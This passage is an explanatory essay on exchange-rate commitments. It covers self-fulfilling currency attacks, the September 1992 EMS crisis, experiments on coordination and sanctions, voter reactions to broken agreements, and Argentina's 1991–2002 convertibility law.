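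In January 1991, twenty months before Europe's exchange rates came under attack, Obstfeld concluded that an exit cost that produces the best possible escape clause when people expect few devaluations can produce a much worse result when they expect many. Expecting more devaluations pushes up wages, which raises unemployment at the existing exchange rate, so the government devalues for smaller shocks than it otherwise would.

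He worked through several numerical cases and expressed each loss as the percentage by which the economy's shocks would have to grow to do equal harm under a government that could commit itself perfectly. In the mildest case, the government has little temptation to inflate and is fairly reluctant to accommodate wage rises. The right exit cost then leads to a single outcome, with a loss of 26 percent, compared with 41 percent under a rigid peg. In the most alarming case, the temptation is twice as large and the government is more accommodating. The best outcome is then a loss of 87 percent, compared with 100 percent under a rigid peg, but the same exit cost can also lead to losses of 240 or 329 percent. In the 329 percent outcome, people expect the government to devalue in almost every period, and it nearly always does.

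An escape clause can do harm even while nobody uses it, because wages and interest rates stay too high under any peg that people don't believe will last. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy well. In 1989, Italian unemployment was 12.0 percent against a European Community average of 9.6, and unit labor costs rose by 6.3 percent against an average of 2.6. The Italian government paid 12.7 percent on three-month bills, while German banks lent to each other at 7.1 percent. He admitted that Italy's large public debt could explain some of this.

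A different kind of escape clause may have the opposite effect. In *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics*, Christiano and Takahashi (2019) study a central bank that normally sets interest rates by a formula and find that a particular escape clause rules out the bad outcomes. The crucial difference is probably what the government does after invoking the clause. In Obstfeld's model it gives people the devaluation they expected, whereas a clause that changed policy to prove them wrong would discourage them from expecting it.

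### How wide is the range?

Krugman accepted that attacks can be self-fulfilling but thought economists had exaggerated how often they are. Suppose that *u* is sure to grow each month, perhaps because inflation is slowly pricing the country's goods out of foreign markets. Everybody then knows that the peg will fall by the time *u* reaches 4. Investors want to sell just before it falls, so, reasoning backward as in the 1979 model, they attack as soon as *u* passes 2, the earliest point at which they can succeed. There is then no range of *u* in which the peg might either survive or fall.

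If the situation could either worsen or improve, the range shrinks but does not disappear. By Krugman's formula, the peg must fall once *u* passes 4/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the chance of deterioration. At even odds, this threshold is about 2.7, so only shocks between 2 and 2.7 leave the outcome open. Large speculators might narrow the range further, since they can profit by starting the attack themselves.

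Investors may also be unsure how determined the government is. Suppose the exit cost is equally likely to be 4 or 9, and *u* is sure to keep growing. Krugman's analysis predicts an attack when *u* reaches about 2.7, which succeeds only if the cost is 4. If the government holds out, the pressure eases until *u* reaches 3, when a second attack succeeds even if the cost is 9. Each investor is betting on a reasonable chance of profit, but the first attack also reveals how much pain the government will accept.

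Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, questioned the idea of two possible outcomes more directly. They found that it depends on the unrealistic assumption that all investors know the exact state of the economy and know that everybody else knows it. In their model, each investor instead gets a slightly inaccurate private reading of the economy. Even a tiny error makes investors unsure what the others have seen.

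In the worked example, investors who read the shock as just above 4 sell because the peg will probably fall anyway. Those who read it as just below 4 know that many others may have read it as above 4 and will sell, so they sell too. That gives investors with slightly lower readings a reason to sell as well. The reasoning also works upward from 2. Investors who read the shock as just below 2 expect an attack to fail and don't sell, which makes selling riskier for those with slightly higher readings. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single point, and the peg falls only if the shock is above it.

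That point depends on the cost of speculation. Suppose expected devaluation rises in proportion to the share of investors who attack, up to *u* when all of them do. With a shock of 3, the peg falls if more than a third of them attack. Investors at the dividing point cannot tell whether most others have higher or lower readings, so they should treat every share of attackers as equally likely. If trading costs equal half the profit from a successful attack, these investors need a 50 percent chance of success to break even. This puts the dividing point at about 2.7, where the peg falls if half the investors attack. If trading costs are only a tenth of the profit, the dividing point drops to about 2.1. Lower trading costs therefore bring down pegs that would otherwise have survived.

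Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extend the result to a wider class of cases, and experimenters have since tested it in the laboratory. The result explains attacks without relying on a mysterious change of mood, but it doesn't make them easy to predict. Near the dividing point, a very small change in conditions can set off an attack, which can succeed even if everybody knows that the economy is sound enough for the peg to survive otherwise. The model also allows two outcomes when all investors see the same precise information and know that they do. Morris and Shin therefore think that how openly a central bank conducts and explains its policy matters a good deal.

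### September 1992

The European Monetary System pegged exchange rates but let members change them, and they did so eleven times between 1979 and January 1987, according to Eichengreen and Wyplosz (1993), in *The Unstable EMS*. Unlike under the gold standard, devalued currencies did not return to their old rates, so investors had good reason to sell before each realignment. Legal limits on moving money abroad restrained this selling. Giavazzi (1989), in *The exchange-rate question in Europe*, called the system "addicted" to these controls and questioned whether it could survive without them. When Italy lifted some of them in May 1987, a severe attack on the lira followed. The government had so much debt to refinance that it couldn't raise interest rates enough to stop the outflow, so it temporarily suspended the liberalization.

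European law then required most members to remove their controls by July 1990, and by then they had also stopped realigning. For a while, the combination worked because people expected it to. Members had agreed in the Maastricht treaty to form a monetary union, which gave governments a strong reason to hold their rates until the union began. In June 1992, Danish voters rejected the treaty.

The lira weakened first. On 4 September, Italy's central bank raised its discount rate by 1.75 points to 15 percent, but within about a week the lira had fallen through its floor. Britain had borrowed $14.5 billion in foreign currency in early September to defend the pound. On 16 September, the Bank of England reportedly spent as much as $20 billion, half its reserves. It raised its interest rate from 10 to 12 percent and announced a further rise to 15, but the government withdrew the pound from the exchange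 rate mechanism that evening. Italy withdrew the same night, and Spain devalued by 5 percent. Portugal and Ireland devalued within the next few months.

Sweden was not a member but had pegged the krona to the other European currencies, and it defended the peg far more fiercely. In September its central bank raised the marginal lending rate for banks to 500 percent, and the attack failed. Sweden held the peg until 19 November, when a new attack forced it to let the krona float.

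The interest rates look less strange when converted to weekly rates. At 500 percent a year, borrowing kronor to bet against them costs almost 10 percent a week, which is worthwhile only if a large devaluation is likely and imminent. At 15 percent a year, a week's interest is about 0.3 percent. A speculator who saw a one in ten chance that the pound would fall by 10 percent within the week would still expect to profit by selling it. Britain's rate rises therefore hurt borrowers at home without deterring speculators.

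Eichengreen and Wyplosz compared several explanations for the crisis. They found little sign that high inflation had made the weaker countries' goods too expensive, except in Italy. Another possible cause was German reunification, which raised demand in Germany and meant that prices elsewhere had to fall relative to German ones, but most members had already made this adjustment before the crisis. The two economists concluded that expectations about future policy fitted the facts better, and that some of the attacks may have been self-fulfilling. A survey of currency dealers gave some support to this view.

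They also explained why an attack might bring about the policy change that speculators expected. To join the monetary union, a country had to keep its exchange rate within the agreed limits for two years "without severe tensions". An attack that forced a devaluation could disqualify the country, and its government would then have no reason to keep the high interest rates it had accepted in order to join. In the worked example, the attack removes part of what had deterred the government from leaving.

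Eichengreen and Wyplosz cite Britain as an example. It had kept interest rates high for more than two years, then halved its discount rate after leaving the peg, under the same government and chancellor. The cuts suggest that the peg had been holding rates above the level the government wanted. But Britain is an awkward example of the treaty's incentives, because it had negotiated the right to stay out of the single currency. A simpler reading is that the government had wanted lower rates all along and the attack gave it a chance to cut them.

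Statistical evidence also supported the view that expectations were decisive. Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz (1994), in *Speculative Attacks on Pegged Exchange Rates*, compared periods of crisis and calm in 22 countries between 1967 and 1992. For the European mechanism, they could not reject the hypothesis that the main economic variables behaved similarly in crisis and calm periods. This counts against the 1979 model, which predicts visible deficits and rapid money creation before an attack. It is weaker evidence that the attacks were self-fulfilling, because a test with few crises can easily miss real differences.

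Krugman adds that economic pressure on a government may build up without showing in such data. Even if unemployment stays constant, it does more harm over time, as families use up their savings and people who have been out of work for years become harder to employ. A government may also be close to an election or losing its majority. He thinks people too readily conclude from a successful attack that it would have worked earlier. Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff had written that an attack on the pound would certainly have succeeded in August 1992. But investors did not know then how little pain Britain would accept, and they could reasonably think it might respond as Sweden did a month later.

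Sweden's two attacks fit Krugman's account of markets testing a government's resolve. The British case is inconclusive, because proving that the crisis was self-fulfilling would require showing that the pound could have fallen months earlier and might also have survived. Morris and Shin cite Eichengreen and Wyplosz for the view that the system had been ripe for attack for at least two years. If so, the peg spent a long time in a state that should be brief under Krugman's model. But no attack as large as the one that ended the peg took place in those years, so it is unknown whether one would have succeeded.

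Later work took a middle position. *On the Fundamentals of Self-Fulfilling Speculative Attacks* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo, 2000) models crises that hit banks and currencies together, in which the state of the economy determines whether a crisis will happen and self-fulfilling beliefs determine when. *The EMS Crisis in Retrospect* (Eichengreen, 2001) also gives more weight to fragile domestic banks and borrowers. Defending a peg with high interest rates damages banks, so investors have reason to doubt that a government with weak banks will keep rates high for long.

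On this reading, investors could rationally attack the pound even though Britain's peg was not bound to fall in September. The government had become unwilling to bear much more to defend the peg, and capital could move freely enough for investors to test its resolve.

The two sides recommend different remedies. If deficits or overvalued currencies cause the attacks, governments should correct those or devalue early. Eichengreen and Wyplosz instead proposed a tax on currency trades, or a rule requiring speculators to leave interest-free deposits at the central bank. In Morris and Shin's model, such measures would work by raising the cost of an attack. European governments adopted neither measure. After further attacks in the summer of 1993, they widened the exchange-rate bands to 15 percent on either side, which gave speculators a less certain target. In 1999, eleven countries fixed their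 rates permanently by adopting the euro.

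## Experiments on choosing, attacking and leaving commitments

Experimenters can stage a small speculative attack on a currency many times under different rules, such as costlier trading or better-informed investors, which nobody can do with the real attack on the pound in September 1992. They have also tested whether people will accept enforcement they could avoid and how voters react when a government breaks a commitment.

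### Staged attacks

In *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels turned the attack models into a game played by 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. They later published the experiment as *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004).

The students played in groups of 15. In each situation the computer drew a number between 10 and 90, with higher numbers standing for a weaker economy. Each player could take a safe payment of 20 points or join an attack, which paid the drawn number if enough players joined and nothing otherwise. In the most common version, an attack needed ten players when the number was 40 and five when it was 60. The instructions called the two choices A and B and never mentioned currencies. Everybody saw the number in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each player saw a private reading of it, as in Morris and Shin's model,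 which could be off by up to 10 points.

In theory, when everybody sees the number, a group could start attacking anywhere between 20, where success begins to pay more than the safe choice, and 76, where one player can bring down the peg alone. In practice, each group quickly settled on a threshold and kept to it. Each session had two stages of 80 draws each, and in 24 of the 26 stages with public information, a single number separated every failed attack from every successful one. Groups behaved consistently under the same conditions, rather than swinging between calm and panic as the idea of self-fulfilling crises might suggest.

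Groups with identical payoffs settled on different thresholds. One group's attacks always succeeded above 36, while another's always failed below 47. A peg at 40 would have fallen to the first group and survived the second, but an outsider who had not watched them play could not have known which group would break it. Investors in 1992 were in a similar position because they had no series of earlier attacks on the pound to learn from.

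The experimenters also varied the safe payment, which works like the cost of speculating, and the number of attackers needed. The table gives the average thresholds for students new to the game. Only two groups played each version that required fewer attackers, so those rows are less certain.

| Safe payment | Attackers needed at 40 | Theory, private readings | Observed, private readings | Observed, public number |
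|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 of 15 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 10 of 15 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 6 of 15 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 10 of 15 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

Both changes discouraged attacks, as Morris and Shin's theory predicts, which gives some support to the tax on currency trades that Eichengreen and Wyplosz proposed. But a higher safe payment deterred players much less than the theory predicts. In the version with the higher hurdle and private readings, raising the safe payment from 20 to 50 should have raised the threshold by 24 points, but the threshold rose by only about 11. When the safe payment was 50, players attacked almost as soon as a successful attack would pay more than that.

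Making the number public lowered the threshold by about 2.5 points, which raised the chance of a successful attack by about 3 percentage points but did not make attacks harder to predict. Heinemann and colleagues conclude that a more open central bank may face slightly more attacks, but they found no sign of the instability that theorists had feared public information would cause.

When the safe payment was 20, groups that had already played with a safe payment of 50 attacked about 5 points sooner than groups that had not. The experimenters think these players may have learned to trust one another to join an attack. If so, one successful attack could make the next more likely, which would fit how speculators moved from currency to currency in 1992.

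Players chose roughly as if each thought every other player had a two in three chance of attacking. The experimenters arrived at this figure after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, later found that Morris and Shin's kind of prediction does worse when players differ. Their choices then fit better with the simple assumption that every possible share of attackers is equally likely. This is a serious limit on the theory, because real markets contain both large funds and small savers.

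The game also leaves out the government. The peg falls automatically once enough players attack, and nobody raises interest rates, borrows reserves or decides that defending the peg is no longer worthwhile. The game can therefore show how attackers coordinate, but not how much economic damage a government will accept before abandoning the peg.

### Choosing to be punished

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published a well-known experiment on accepting enforcement in 2006. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication in seven European countries and also describes the original design and results.

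Twelve people play 30 rounds, choosing between two groups before each round. Each player receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into the group's pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among the group's members. If all twelve are in the same group, a player gets back only about 0.13 of each token contributed, so a selfish player gives nothing, even though everyone would earn more if everyone gave. Players in both groups also receive another 20 tokens each round. In one group, members can spend these to reward or punish each other, and each token spent on punishment takes three from its target. In the other, members can only keep them.

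In the original experiment, 37 percent of the 84 players chose the group with sanctions in the first round and 93 percent chose it in the last. By then, members of that group gave an average of 19.3 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other group. They earned 51.4 tokens, close to the 52 they would get if everyone gave everything and nobody spent tokens on sanctions. Members of the other group earned 41.9.

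In the early rounds, members of the sanctioning group earned about 6 tokens less per round than the other group, because they were paying for punishments that had not yet changed anyone's behavior. This resembles the recession that Giavazzi and Giovannini describe when a central bank tightens policy before people believe it. The players could wait out the early losses and compare both groups' average earnings after every round. A government with an election coming may not wait, and it never sees how its country would have done without the commitment.

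The replication had 1,008 participants, 144 in each of seven laboratories, and met all its criteria for success in five of them. In Oxford only 64 percent chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw members of the sanctioning group did not earn significantly more than other players. The original account of how sanctions became popular held up less well than the finding that they did. Players showed no clear initial preference for avoiding sanctions in any laboratory, and in Valencia and Zurich they preferred sanctions from the start. Joining the sanctioning group also did not guarantee large contributions. In Valencia 92 percent chose sanctions in the last round, but they gave only 10.7 tokens on average.

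In this game the members punish each other, whereas a government that ties its hands usually gives that job to an outsider. An experiment by the economist Ernst Fehr and a colleague comes closer to this arrangement. When judges decided on sanctions, players were almost never punished for cooperating. Such spiteful punishment can discourage people from contributing, so the result modestly supports separating the enforcer from the parties.

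Real commitments also differ in how freely governments choose them. Bulgaria, for example, adopted its currency board under pressure from the IMF. Comparing groups that adopted a rule with groups that did not is not enough to show whether people respond differently to a rule they chose. The adopters may have been more cooperative all along, and this selection effect can make the rule look effective.

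Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four and had them play ten rounds in changing pairs. If both players cooperated, each got 50 points, and if both defected, each got 40. A player who defected against a cooperator got 60 and left the other with 10. By the tenth round only 7 percent cooperated. The groups then voted on a fine that would reduce the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 60 to 48. The computer counted the votes in some groups and ignored them in others, where it imposed the fine or withheld it at random. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, some because their group had chosen it and others because the computer had imposed it.

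Among people who had voted for the fine, 82 percent cooperated in the next round if the vote had brought it in, and 58 percent if the computer had imposed it. Those who had voted against it cooperated about equally often in both cases (41 and 42 percent). With the mix of voters held constant, the fine raised cooperation by about 50 percentage points when chosen and 36 when imposed, so it was roughly 40 percent more effective when chosen. The comparison among supporters rests on only 55 and 33 people, but the gap stayed between 20 and 32 points in all ten remaining rounds.

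The fine was so weak that, even with it in place, cooperating earned a player more only if the partner was more than 94 percent likely to cooperate. Its success therefore depended heavily on what players expected of each other. Dal Bó and colleagues rule out that the vote worked only by revealing how others had voted. Perhaps choosing a rule together leads people to expect cooperation. *The Democracy Effect* fits this explanation. It confirms the result in the 2010 data but finds no such effect in an experiment where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on others' effort. A vote may therefore help more with commitments that need others' trust, such as a currency peg, than with rules that each person can follow alone.

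Forty-seven percent voted against a fine that could have left everybody better off. Students with higher mathematics scores were more likely to support it, so some opponents may not have seen how it would help. Others may reasonably have doubted that it would change anyone's behavior.

In both games the software carries out every penalty. Players cannot refuse to pay, hide what they did or repeal the rule during a round. Gürerk's players can leave the sanctioning group before any round, but they do so without penalty and without breaking a promise. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that enforcement can help people who accept it, and that they may come to prefer it, but very little evidence about what people do when a commitment harms them and they can defy it.

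### Asking voters about broken promises

Fearon's account of tying hands depends on voters who punish a leader for breaking a public pledge. In a real crisis, it is hard to tell whether voters object to the broken pledge or to the new policy. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2014) separated the two in a survey experiment on trade agreements. Only respondents with no opinion on trade reacted much to the news that their leader had broken an agreement, while those who already supported or opposed trade barriers reacted little.

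This is awkward for governments that hope to tie their hands through public opinion. A commitment usually comes under strain after its effects have become a political issue, and by then fewer undecided voters probably remain to object on principle.

Leaving an organization altogether might provoke a stronger response, since people tend to prefer what they already have. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, ran four experiments in the United States. Shortly before the 2020 election, they told respondents that international organizations can be useful but sometimes fall short, and asked whether the country should stay in imperfect ones. Twenty-five percent said it definitely should, 40 percent said it probably should, and only 9 percent definitely wanted to leave.

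In one experiment, respondents saw pairs of invented candidates for the 2028 presidential election, whose positions on withdrawal varied along with their other policies and personal details. The main analysis covers 1,824 respondents who passed two attention checks. Candidates who called for withdrawal gained support among Republicans and lost it among Democrats. In separate experiments, describing an exit as serving the national interest made people, mainly independents, more favorable to it. This argument accounts for more than 90 percent of the reasons American politicians have given for withdrawals and threats to withdraw since 1919.

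Although a majority of respondents favored staying, the United States has since announced plans to leave 66 international organizations (United Nations University, 2026). Respondents can favor membership and still vote on other issues, and most people will never have to base their vote for president on membership in the World Meteorological Organization, one of the survey's examples. Opinions about leaving a currency board could be much stronger, because people's savings and debts depend on it.

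Voters may also change their minds to match their leader's decision. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026), Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate describe a survey they ran in January 2025, when people suspected but did not yet know that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. They randomly assigned respondents to read that experts thought withdrawal was likely, unlikely or uncertain. Those who read that it was likely supported the agreement less, especially Republicans. When the researchers surveyed some of the same people again after President Trump announced the withdrawal, Republican support had fallen by 9.3 points.

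The randomized part of the study is good evidence that the prospect of leaving weakens support. The 9.3-point fall is weaker evidence, because respondents had also lived through an inauguration and weeks of other political news. Still, both results go against the idea that a leader who breaks a commitment reliably loses his own supporters. They suggest that these supporters may instead decide the agreement was not worth much.

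A parallel survey in Argentina found a similar effect when people read that their own country might leave. Their support for some other international agreements also fell, mostly for those on human rights and security, while support for economic agreements changed little. News of the American exit hardly changed Argentine support for the Paris agreement, so the study gives little reason to expect one country's withdrawal to lead others to withdraw by changing public opinion there.

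Voters in the remaining countries also affect how much a country loses by leaving. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, argues that these voters weigh the harm a harsh response would do to them against the risk that leniency will damage their country's reputation and encourage others to break the rules. When a harsh response would hurt them badly, they tend to favor compromise. If Walter is right, a country whose partners depend heavily on it may be able to leave on better terms than a small one, even if both have broken the same promise.

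## Case history: Argentina's convertibility law, 1991 to 2002

In April 1991 Argentina promised by law to exchange its currency for US dollars at a fixed rate. The promise lasted almost eleven years and stayed popular nearly to the end. In January 2002 a new president ended it within a week of taking office. Many Argentines had saved and borrowed in the belief that a peso would always be worth a dollar, so they had more at stake than the players in the experiments, who risked only a few tokens when they chose a rule.

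### One peso, one dollar

Argentines had good reason to doubt their government's promises about money. Inflation ran at roughly 100 percent a year or more from 1975 to 1990, and the economy barely grew after 1976, according to *Understanding Argentina's Economic Collapse* (Pigeon, 2002). In 1985 the government introduced a new currency, the austral, worth 1,000 old pesos, and said the central bank would stop financing its deficits. That plan faded within two years, and another collapsed in 1989 after six months. The IMF kept lending for most of this time despite repeated programme failures, according to *The Argentine Drama* (de Beaufort Wijnholds, 2003). De Beaufort Wijnholds sat on the IMF's Executive Board, which approves its loans, from 1994 to 2002.

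After a second bout of hyperinflation took the annual rate to 12,000 percent, the economy minister, Domingo Cavallo, proposed the convertibility law, which Congress passed in March 1991. From 1 April the central bank had to sell dollars at 10,000 australes each. In January 1992 a new peso replaced 10,000 australes, so one peso equalled one dollar. The law also required foreign reserves to back the money the central bank created, and it banned contracts that raised local-currency payments in line with inflation.

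The convertibility system was close to a true currency board but slightly looser, because the central bank could count some of the Argentine government's own dollar bonds towards the peso's backing. Such bonds lose value when people doubt the government, which is also when the backing matters most.

Monthly inflation fell from 27 percent in February 1991 to 2.8 percent in May. The figures below come from *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), a report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the IMF's work independently of its management.

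| Year | Growth (%) | Inflation, December to December (%) | Public debt (% of GDP) | Foreign reserves ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 10.5 | 84.0 | 34.8 | 6.2 |
| 1993 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 30.6 | 14.0 |
| 1995 | −2.8 | 1.6 | 36.7 | 14.5 |
| 1997 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 37.7 | 22.3 |
| 1998 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 40.9 | 24.8 |
| 1999 | −3.4 | −1.8 | 47.6 | 26.3 |
| 2000 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 50.9 | 25.1 |
| 2001 | −4.4 | −1.5 | 62.2 | 14.6 |

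Inflation took about two years to reach single digits, and the exchange rate could not fall in the meantime. By the end of 1993, the price of Argentine goods relative to foreign ones had risen by more than 50 percent. Giavazzi and Pagano describe this loss of competitiveness, which in Argentina came at the very start of convertibility.

The first serious test followed Mexico's devaluation in December 1994. Depositors pulled money out of Argentine banks, and in April 1995 the government suspended five banks that had run short of cash. It also cut public wages and raised value-added tax from 18 to 21 percent, shortly before a presidential election. The IMF extended its loan programme. Output fell 2.8 percent that year, but the peg held, President Carlos Menem won a second term in May, and growth returned in 1996.

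Those measures probably strengthened the promise more than the law had, because people could now see what the government would put up with to keep it. From early 1996 until the autumn of 1997, interest rates on pesos were usually less than two percentage points above those on dollars, and sometimes no higher. Lenders evidently saw little risk of a large devaluation soon.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office thinks this may have been the last chance to leave the peg without severe damage. But Menem's prestige depended on the peg, people remembered hyperinflation, and nothing seemed wrong. A government is least likely to look for a way out of a commitment while it is working, even though leaving would do the least damage then.

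### Recession and debts in dollars

Several shocks hit Argentina's economy within about a year. Russia defaulted in August 1998, and foreign investors pulled back from all developing countries. World prices for Argentina's exports fell. The dollar rose against European currencies, and the peso rose with it because the two were pegged. In January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its currency fall steeply. The US Federal Reserve then raised interest rates by 1.75 points between mid-1999 and mid-2000 to suit the American economy, while Argentina was in recession.

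With the exchange rate fixed, Argentine goods could become cheaper only if wages and prices fell, and prices were falling by 1 or 2 percent a year. In July 2001 IMF staff put the peso's overvaluation at up to 15 percent, while two World Bank economists cited by de Beaufort Wijnholds estimated about 55 percent. Even a 15 percent overvaluation would have taken roughly ten years to remove at that pace if prices abroad had not changed.

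Devaluing was dangerous too, because almost 90 percent of the public debt was in foreign currencies. At the end of 2000 the debt was about 51 percent of GDP. If the peso had lost half its value and output in pesos had stayed the same, the ratio would have risen to about 97 percent. Many firms and households also owed dollars but earned pesos. They had borrowed this way because they trusted the peg, and that trust had steadily increased the damage that leaving it would do. As in the earlier model, a bad enough slump could still break the peg, even though leaving it would do great damage.

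The dollar debt grew partly because the law stopped the government from printing money to cover its deficits but did not stop it from borrowing abroad. De Beaufort Wijnholds calls this borrowing an "alternative escape route" from discipline. McCallum's objection that delegation only relocates the temptation fits well here.

The IMF could have policed the borrowing, since it had programmes with Argentina almost continuously from 1991. But Argentina missed its annual deficit targets every year from 1994, and the IMF repeatedly waived them. The IMF also moved from judging whether Argentina's policies suited the peg to endorsing the peg itself. In October 1998, with the recession already under way, the IMF's managing director called Argentina's recent experience "exemplary" at a press conference. By then the IMF's own reputation depended partly on the peg, which made it a less willing enforcer.

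Menem responded to the Brazilian devaluation by proposing to replace the peso with the dollar altogether. This strengthened the promise for a while, because it signaled to investors that he was not thinking of devaluing. But public spending rose before the October 1999 election, and the combined deficit of all levels of government doubled to 4.2 percent of GDP. Both main parties campaigned on keeping the peg. The winner, Fernando de la Rúa, did not pursue dollarization.

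### How the promise eroded

De la Rúa took office in December 1999 and did not question the exchange rate. In March 2000 the IMF approved a $7.2 billion loan that his government said it did not intend to use. The recession continued, and the vice president resigned in October after a bribery scandal in the Senate. By the end of the year Argentina could hardly borrow from private lenders.

In December 2000 the government announced a first rescue package of almost $40 billion, which it called the *blindaje*, or shield. The IMF's share was $13.7 billion. About $20 billion was supposed to come from private institutions, but they had agreed only to lend at market rates, which committed them to very little. The package made the promise of convertibility more credible for about two months, until it became clear in February that the government would miss its new deficit target.

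The economy minister resigned on 2 March 2001. His successor, Ricardo López Murphy, proposed spending cuts and other savings worth about 1 percent of GDP, and political opposition forced him out on 19 March. The cuts would have strengthened the promise of convertibility. His departure suggested that politicians would not accept even moderate cuts to keep that promise, and depositors withdrew money faster.

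**Cavallo's return.** De la Rúa then brought back Cavallo, who had introduced the law. Cavallo won emergency powers from Congress and a new tax on financial transactions, which raised money and briefly calmed depositors. On 9 April the authorities let banks count up to 2 billion pesos of government bonds towards the liquid funds they had to hold. This small evasion of the promise helped the government borrow by weakening depositors' protection.

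A week later Cavallo asked Congress to tie the peso to the dollar and the euro in equal parts, starting only when one euro was worth one dollar. The plan made some economic sense because only about 15 percent of Argentina's trade was with the United States. It would also have changed nothing on the first day. But it showed that the government was willing to rewrite the law's central clause, and many took it as a sign that Argentina would leave the peg. Congress passed it in June.

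On 26 April the government replaced the central bank's president amid allegations connected with money laundering. The exchange rate did not move, but the bank's independence had helped support the peg since 1992. The dismissal looked to investors like a further step towards abandoning the peg.

In a debt swap in early June, bondholders exchanged about $29.5 billion of government bonds for later-maturing ones. The government avoided about $15 billion in payments up to 2005 but added about $65 billion in payments after that. Even at a discount rate of 12 percent a year, the swap increased the present value of the debt by about $1.3 billion. It gave the government more time to keep its convertibility promise, but many investors concluded that a government willing to accept such terms was close to default.

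On 15 June Cavallo announced a subsidy for exporters and a matching charge on importers, with energy excluded. Both were based on the planned peg to a mix of dollars and euros. With the euro at 85 US cents, for example, a peso tied half to each currency would be worth 92.5 cents, so an exporter who earned a dollar would receive about 1.08 pesos, 8 centavos of it from the state. This devalued the peso for trade through the budget while the official rate stayed at one to one, which makes it a clear case of quiet exit and, in effect, an admission that the official rate was wrong.

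In July domestic banks refused to lend the government more money. Congress then passed a zero-deficit law, which required the government to cut wages, pensions and other spending across the board whenever it expected a deficit. On paper this was the strictest promise yet, but it also showed that the government had run out of money, and few people expected the cuts to last. By late July Argentina's bonds yielded about 16 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, up from less than 10 at the time of the swap.

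**Provincial money.** The provinces were also short of pesos. In August 2001 the province of Buenos Aires began to pay part of its wages in *patacones*, small-denomination bonds that shops accepted as cash, and several other provinces issued similar bonds. None of this money was backed by dollars. The convertibility law limited how much money the central bank could create, so the provinces got around it by issuing their own.

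On 7 September the IMF agreed to a second rescue, increasing its loan by $8 billion to a total of $22 billion. It paid out $5 billion at once and set aside $3 billion to support a debt restructuring. At a meeting about a week before the final decision, senior staff had put the chance of success at 20 to 30 percent at most, and a clear majority of those present opposed the increase. The Executive Board normally decides by consensus, but this time de Beaufort Wijnholds and his Swiss colleague were recorded as abstaining.

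The Dutch director objected that the programme relied on a budget surplus of 6 percent of GDP before interest payments, but Argentina had not exceeded 1.5 percent in ten years. He called this a "leap of faith" and doubted that such deep cuts made sense in a long recession. The loan was meant to strengthen the promise, but this time the market relief ended before the board voted.

### Freeze, default and repeal

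In late November, depositors withdrew more than $3.6 billion in three days, bringing the banks' losses since January to a fifth of their deposits. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to $250 a week from each account and restricted transfers abroad. Argentines called the freeze the *corralito*, or little pen. A peso in the bank was still officially worth a dollar, but its owner could hardly exchange it for one. The government had largely stopped keeping its promise to exchange pesos for dollars five weeks before it repealed the law.

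On 5 December 2001 the IMF said it could not complete its latest review of the programme and withheld $1.3 billion. The federal deficit was heading for $9.1 billion against a target of $6.5 billion. The IMF had granted waivers for years, and by the time it enforced its conditions, Argentina could no longer meet them. The bank run and deposit freeze had come before the halted review, which only hastened the end of convertibility.

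Protests against the freeze turned deadly. Cavallo resigned on 19 December and de la Rúa the next day. On 23 December an interim president, Adolfo Rodríguez Saá, announced a partial default on the foreign debt. The default made the state's other promises hard to believe, although the convertibility law was still in force.

Eduardo Duhalde became president on 1 January 2002. Five days later, the same legislature that had promised the peg openly ended it with an emergency law. The government first set a rate of 1.40 pesos to the dollar for foreign trade and left other transactions to a market rate. In February it let the peso float completely. The dollar briefly reached 4 pesos in March and stood at 3.4 at the end of the year.

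The government also rewrote private contracts. The emergency law converted utility charges set in dollars into pesos, which later led to many claims by foreign investors. A decree of 3 February converted dollar bank loans at 1 peso to the dollar but dollar deposits at 1.40. A bank with $100 of loans and $100 of deposits was then owed 100 pesos by its borrowers and owed its depositors 140. At the end-2002 exchange rate, those loans were worth about $29 and those deposits about $41. The decree protected borrowers at the expense of savers and banks, and savers who had trusted the peg enough to leave their dollars in Argentina did worse than those who had moved them abroad.

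### Costs and recovery

Output fell by 10.9 percent in 2002 and unemployment rose above 20 percent. Pigeon reports that at least half the population was living in poverty. By then the economy had shrunk by about 18 percent since 1998. Just under half of that loss came before the repeal, while the government was still defending the peg, so the whole slump cannot be attributed to leaving it.

Hyperinflation did not return, though many had feared it would. The price of the dollar more than tripled, but consumer prices rose by only 41 percent in 2002. Argentine goods became very cheap abroad, and imports fell by half. From 2003 the economy grew by 8 or 9 percent a year, passing its 1998 level in 2005. Idle factories, high world prices for farm exports and the suspension of debt payments probably all helped, so the recovery does not prove that an earlier exit would have gone as well. Most bondholders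 accepted large losses in 2005, but some refused and sued Argentina in New York. The country later borrowed from the IMF again.

### Four explanations

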